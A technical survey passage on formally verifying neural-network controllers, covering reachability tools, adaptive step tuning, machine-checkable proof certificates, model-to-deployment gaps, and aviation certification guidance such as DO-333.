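RINO's running time includes computing the inner sets. The speed-ups in the table come from the detailed results. The paper's text gives a range of 13 to 638.5 and doesn't explain the difference. RINO ran with a fixed time step of 0.05, while the other two tools used much shorter steps from an earlier publication. With steps of 0.05, Verisig 2.0 became too imprecise on all but one plant in the comparison, so part of RINO's speed advantage comes from being able to use longer steps.

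RINO handles only networks with smooth activation functions, so it could not have checked the cruise controller, which uses ReLU neurons. An inner approximation also misses an encoding error if it starts from the same trimmed set as the certificate. RINO computes its inner and outer approximations from the same enclosures, so a bug in the enclosures could make both wrong. The check is therefore strongest when a different program computes the inner approximation and starts from the full set given in the requirement.

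### Letting the program choose its settings

Many adaptive methods estimate the error at every step and shorten the step when the estimate exceeds a user-set limit. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff developed automatic tuning for nonlinear plants in CORA (*Adaptive parameter tuning for reachability analysis of nonlinear systems*, 2021). CORA replaces the plant's equations with simpler ones and adds a bound on the error. As with the remainder of a Taylor model, it starts with a trial bound and checks that the error stays within it everywhere in the computed set. If the check fails, CORA must try a larger bound or a shorter step. This check keeps the result sound when tuning changes how tight it is.

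Bjørn and colleagues let the safety property decide the step instead of an error limit, which the user would have to guess in advance. Their method, for linear plants, works as follows:

1. The program chooses a shortest step and doubles it repeatedly to get a list of longer ones.
2. For the shortest step, it computes an enlarged set that covers all motion during the step. For a step twice as long, it joins this set with the set that follows one short step later. The result covers the whole longer step, and the program repeats this for each entry in the list.
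3. It starts with the longest step. If the resulting set touches the unsafe region, the program goes back and halves the step.
4. After four steps without a reduction, it doubles the step again.
5. If even the shortest step fails, it reports that it could not prove safety.

Every set covers all motion during its step, so the result is sound whichever steps the program picks. The method was faster than two fixed-step methods on all seven benchmarks, which had 8 to 578 variables. On the largest, it took 2.6 seconds and 971 steps, while the faster fixed-step method took 123 seconds and 50,000 steps. The program computes the sets only as precisely as the property being checked requires, so checking a new property needs a new run. The method does not yet handle neural controllers.

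A method can also be designed so that settings chosen by hand don't compromise soundness. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) gives the user two such settings. One lets the program remove neurons with similar output ranges and add those ranges to the next layer as uncertainty. The other lets it replace the graph of a ReLU neuron with a triangle that contains it. Both changes can only enlarge the computed set, and the set is exact when both settings are zero. The proof covers discrete-time linear plants with ReLU controllers.

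Tuning can't correct a wrongly encoded problem, and it can even lead to a false certificate. Suppose an analyst trims the faulty cart's starting interval to [2.7, 3.3] and bounds the position and the command separately. The program computes a position interval of [−1.59, −0.21] after one second, and the proof fails. A program that automatically halves its cells would continue until it had 64 cells. The lowest computed position would then be −0.9994, just inside the end of the track, and the program would certify a cart that crashes when it starts at 4. Each calculation is sound for the trimmed interval, but the program can't detect that the analyst left out the dangerous starts.

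If a verification program tunes its own parameters, the known-bad controller has to go through the whole tuning procedure. Testing the controller only with the final settings would not show whether the program would have kept tuning until the bad controller passed.

### Proofs for a second program to check

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), mathematically verifying a mature neural network verifier would be close to infeasible because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof that a second, much simpler program checks, so engineers have to trust only the checker.

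Marabou can produce such proofs. It divides the problem into cases according to which ReLU neurons are on. In each case the network is linear, so the claim that a violation exists becomes a list of linear inequalities. To show that the inequalities contradict each other, Marabou supplies a multiplier for each one. For example, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3 can't all be true, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 4. Finding good multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) checks every case and accepts the proof only if all of them pass.

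Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker that avoids them by using exact arithmetic. Its developers wrote it in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove that the core of the checker is sound. They tried it on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Both checkers accepted all of them, but the Imandra one was slower.

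Producing proofs also slows down the verifier. Proofs take up a lot of memory, and some verifiers have to switch off optimisations that their proof format doesn't support, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. That paper proposes a proof in two parts. One shows that a simplified network satisfies the requirement, and the other shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead removes facts that a proof doesn't need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier ran 7% to 20% longer.

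A proof covers only what its format can express. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marabou's proofs support several piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. Marabou's false verdicts on SoundnessBench were all for networks that are not piecewise linear, so the proof checker would probably not have exposed them.

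### Checked proofs about the plant

For differential equations, researchers have tried both approaches. Immler verified a reachability program itself in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, as *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) recounts. However, CORA and JuliaReach use zonotopes, and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) states that no zonotope reachability tool has been formally verified.

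Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations*, therefore check the output of such a tool. They took 100 zonotopes that JuliaReach had computed for a linear plant with five variables and widened them by about 0.00001 to allow for rounding. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then had to prove two things:

- The first set contains all states that the plant reaches during the first time step.
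- Each later set contains every state that the plant can reach from the previous set in exactly one time step.

Together, these facts show that the sets cover the plant's motion at every moment, including between samples. Both proofs need a small margin, which the widening is meant to provide. KeYmaera X confirmed all 100 sets, so a bug in JuliaReach could no longer make this result false.

Qian and Platzer also prove that if a linear plant stays inside an open safe region (one that excludes its boundary) for a limited time, their logic can prove it using only linear arithmetic. This is useful because proofs about differential equations often end in nonlinear arithmetic, and most programs that solve it produce no proof of their own. The zonotope example still needed some nonlinear arithmetic for the first step. It also had no controller, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a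 neural control loop.

Hellwig and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear plants and unlimited time. They start with a numerically computed control envelope. KeYmaera X must then complete an invariant proof that covers every command the envelope permits. This requires showing that one zonotope lies inside another, which is slow with general methods. A fast numerical program therefore finds coefficients that express the inner zonotope in terms of the outer one, and KeYmaera X only checks them. The condition it checks includes a margin for rounding errors in the coefficients.

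In their published examples, a mass that moves along a line and a jet engine, Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containment by looking at a plot, so the proofs are incomplete. They say that their theorem would allow a formal proof.

The example with the moving mass also shows how a model can differ from the system it describes. In the equations, disturbances can shift the mass by up to 0.1 metres per second. The bound that KeYmaera X proved can't include them, because it allows a deviation of only about a millionth of a metre per second from the undisturbed motion. The bound is correct for a mass without disturbances, but an engineer who applied it to the full model would have a false certificate.

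### What remains outside the proof

A checked proof shows that a statement follows from its assumptions. It doesn't show that the equations describe the real vehicle or that the statement is the requirement the engineers intended. Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check the cruise controller from a trimmed starting set. If NNV's result was right and had come with a proof, a perfect checker would have accepted the proof, even though it covered only the trimmed set.

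Cordeiro and colleagues describe further gaps between a verified network and the machine that uses it. Verifiers usually analyse a copy of the network in ONNX, a standard file format. Engineers often convert the original to ONNX by hand, without proving that the copy behaves the same way. ONNX also doesn't specify the order of calculations, so the copy doesn't determine how the deployed network rounds its results.

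The requirement needs a similar translation. Engineers may state it in metres and seconds, while the network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. A complete argument must show that the network satisfies a condition on its scaled inputs, that this condition implies the intended one in metres and seconds, and that the whole system is safe if the controller meets the intended condition. Most verifiers address only the first part. Cordeiro and colleagues found one language, Vehicle, that supports the translation. It can also pass the result to a proof assistant for the third part. They found no single tool that also covers the differences between the verified and the deployed network.

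### What aviation guidance asks for

Airborne software in civil aircraft generally follows a standard called DO-178C, and DO-333 (RTCA, 2011) is its supplement on formal methods. DO-333 allows mathematical analysis to replace some reviews and tests, on three conditions that bear directly on reachability certificates:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The applicant must justify that the method is sound, which DO-333 defines as never asserting a property that may not be true.
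- The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, for instance about the range of the data or the computer that will run the software.

Setting ε = 5 in the cruise-control check excludes the fastest approaches, so an applicant would have to justify the value by showing that the car never enters those states or by analysing them separately. To justify a time step, the applicant would have to prove that the program covers the motion between samples. If a program's output replaces a verification activity, the program may also have to go through tool qualification, a separate process for showing that engineers can rely on it.

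DO-333 predates today's neural controllers and doesn't cover training. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), treats formal methods as one possible way to verify properties of a trained model, such as robustness. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had earlier tried this in *ForMuLA* (2023) on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. That network doesn't control anything, so the trial didn't involve the time steps and accumulated errors of a closed loop.
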